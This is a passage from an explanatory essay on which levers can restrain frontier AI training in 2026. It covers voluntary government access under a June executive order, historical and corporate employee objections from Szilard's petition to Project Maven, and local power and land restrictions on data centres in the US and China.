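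The administration also has a practical argument for voluntary arrangements, which is that developers know their models better than officials do and may share more if they don't fear losing a licence. Under the June order, companies can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) notes that the order bars its use as a basis for compulsory licences or permits. A licensing power could also be abused. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that even the voluntary scheme could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

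Critics reply that companies in a race can't be relied on to restrain themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the June order doesn't make companies share information about their latest models. If a developer kept a dangerous run secret, the government might not learn of it in time to use its powers.

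The government has also shown, with Fable 5, that it will use compulsion when it sees a threat to national security. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the administration's framework for frontier models as a "de facto" licensing system whose text was unpublished, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. On this view, the United States already restrains developers, but through unpublished rules that officials can apply as they like.

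The argument about China is strongest against a long halt by the United States alone and much weaker against a short one. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September took up about a twentieth of a seven-month lead, and the company thought the repairs were worth the delay. The argument is weaker still against a law that only gives officials the power to stop a run, since they could choose not to use it. The administration can answer that such a power would discourage investment even if unused, and that a future government might use it more freely. Nobody has measured how large either effect would be.

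### Staff and suppliers who object

An engineer on a secret project may know more about it than most of the legislators who fund it. The scientists who built the first atomic bomb were in that position in 1945. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, had helped persuade the US government to start the work. That July he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless he first published detailed surrender terms and Japan refused them.

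Secrecy rules kept the signatories from taking their case to the public, so Szilard sent the petition through official channels. It reached General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and opposed Szilard. Groves held it until 1 August and then sent it to the war secretary's office, where it stayed. Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

By the time the scientists tried to influence how the government used the bomb, it had already tested one. The episode therefore doesn't show that they would have failed if many of them had stopped work earlier. The scientist Joseph Rotblat did leave the Los Alamos laboratory in late 1944, after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and the project continued without him.

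Employees have more influence over a private company than over a national project. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let its contract expire the following year, but the Pentagon found other contractors and expanded the programme.

A company can also refuse, though it may lose business. Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for fully automated killing or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which keeps defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon also has other AI suppliers, as its eight agreements of May 2026 show. A chipmaker would be harder to replace, but the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make American companies accept defence orders and fill them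 first.

### Power and land

Local authorities control things that every large training run needs, and they can withhold them without understanding AI. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. A pause on approvals delays sites still waiting for a connection but doesn't disconnect those that already have one, so a developer with chips running at a site like OpenAI's in Abilene could continue training.

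Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in November, according to Crowell & Moring. Their main complaints were about electricity bills, water and noise, so a developer could address many of these complaints by paying for its own power or building somewhere else. No single town can stop a company that has a choice of sites. If enough towns and states refused data centres, the next generation would take longer to build, giving everyone else more time to find out what it was for.

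A federal project depends less on local consent, because local planning rules generally don't bind the federal government on its own land. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centres. A large site may still need electricity from the regional grid.

China's central government owns the main grid companies and appoints provincial leaders, so a province would find it hard to block a project that Beijing wanted. Beijing can also change a project midway. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, and some projects were suspended before construction began.
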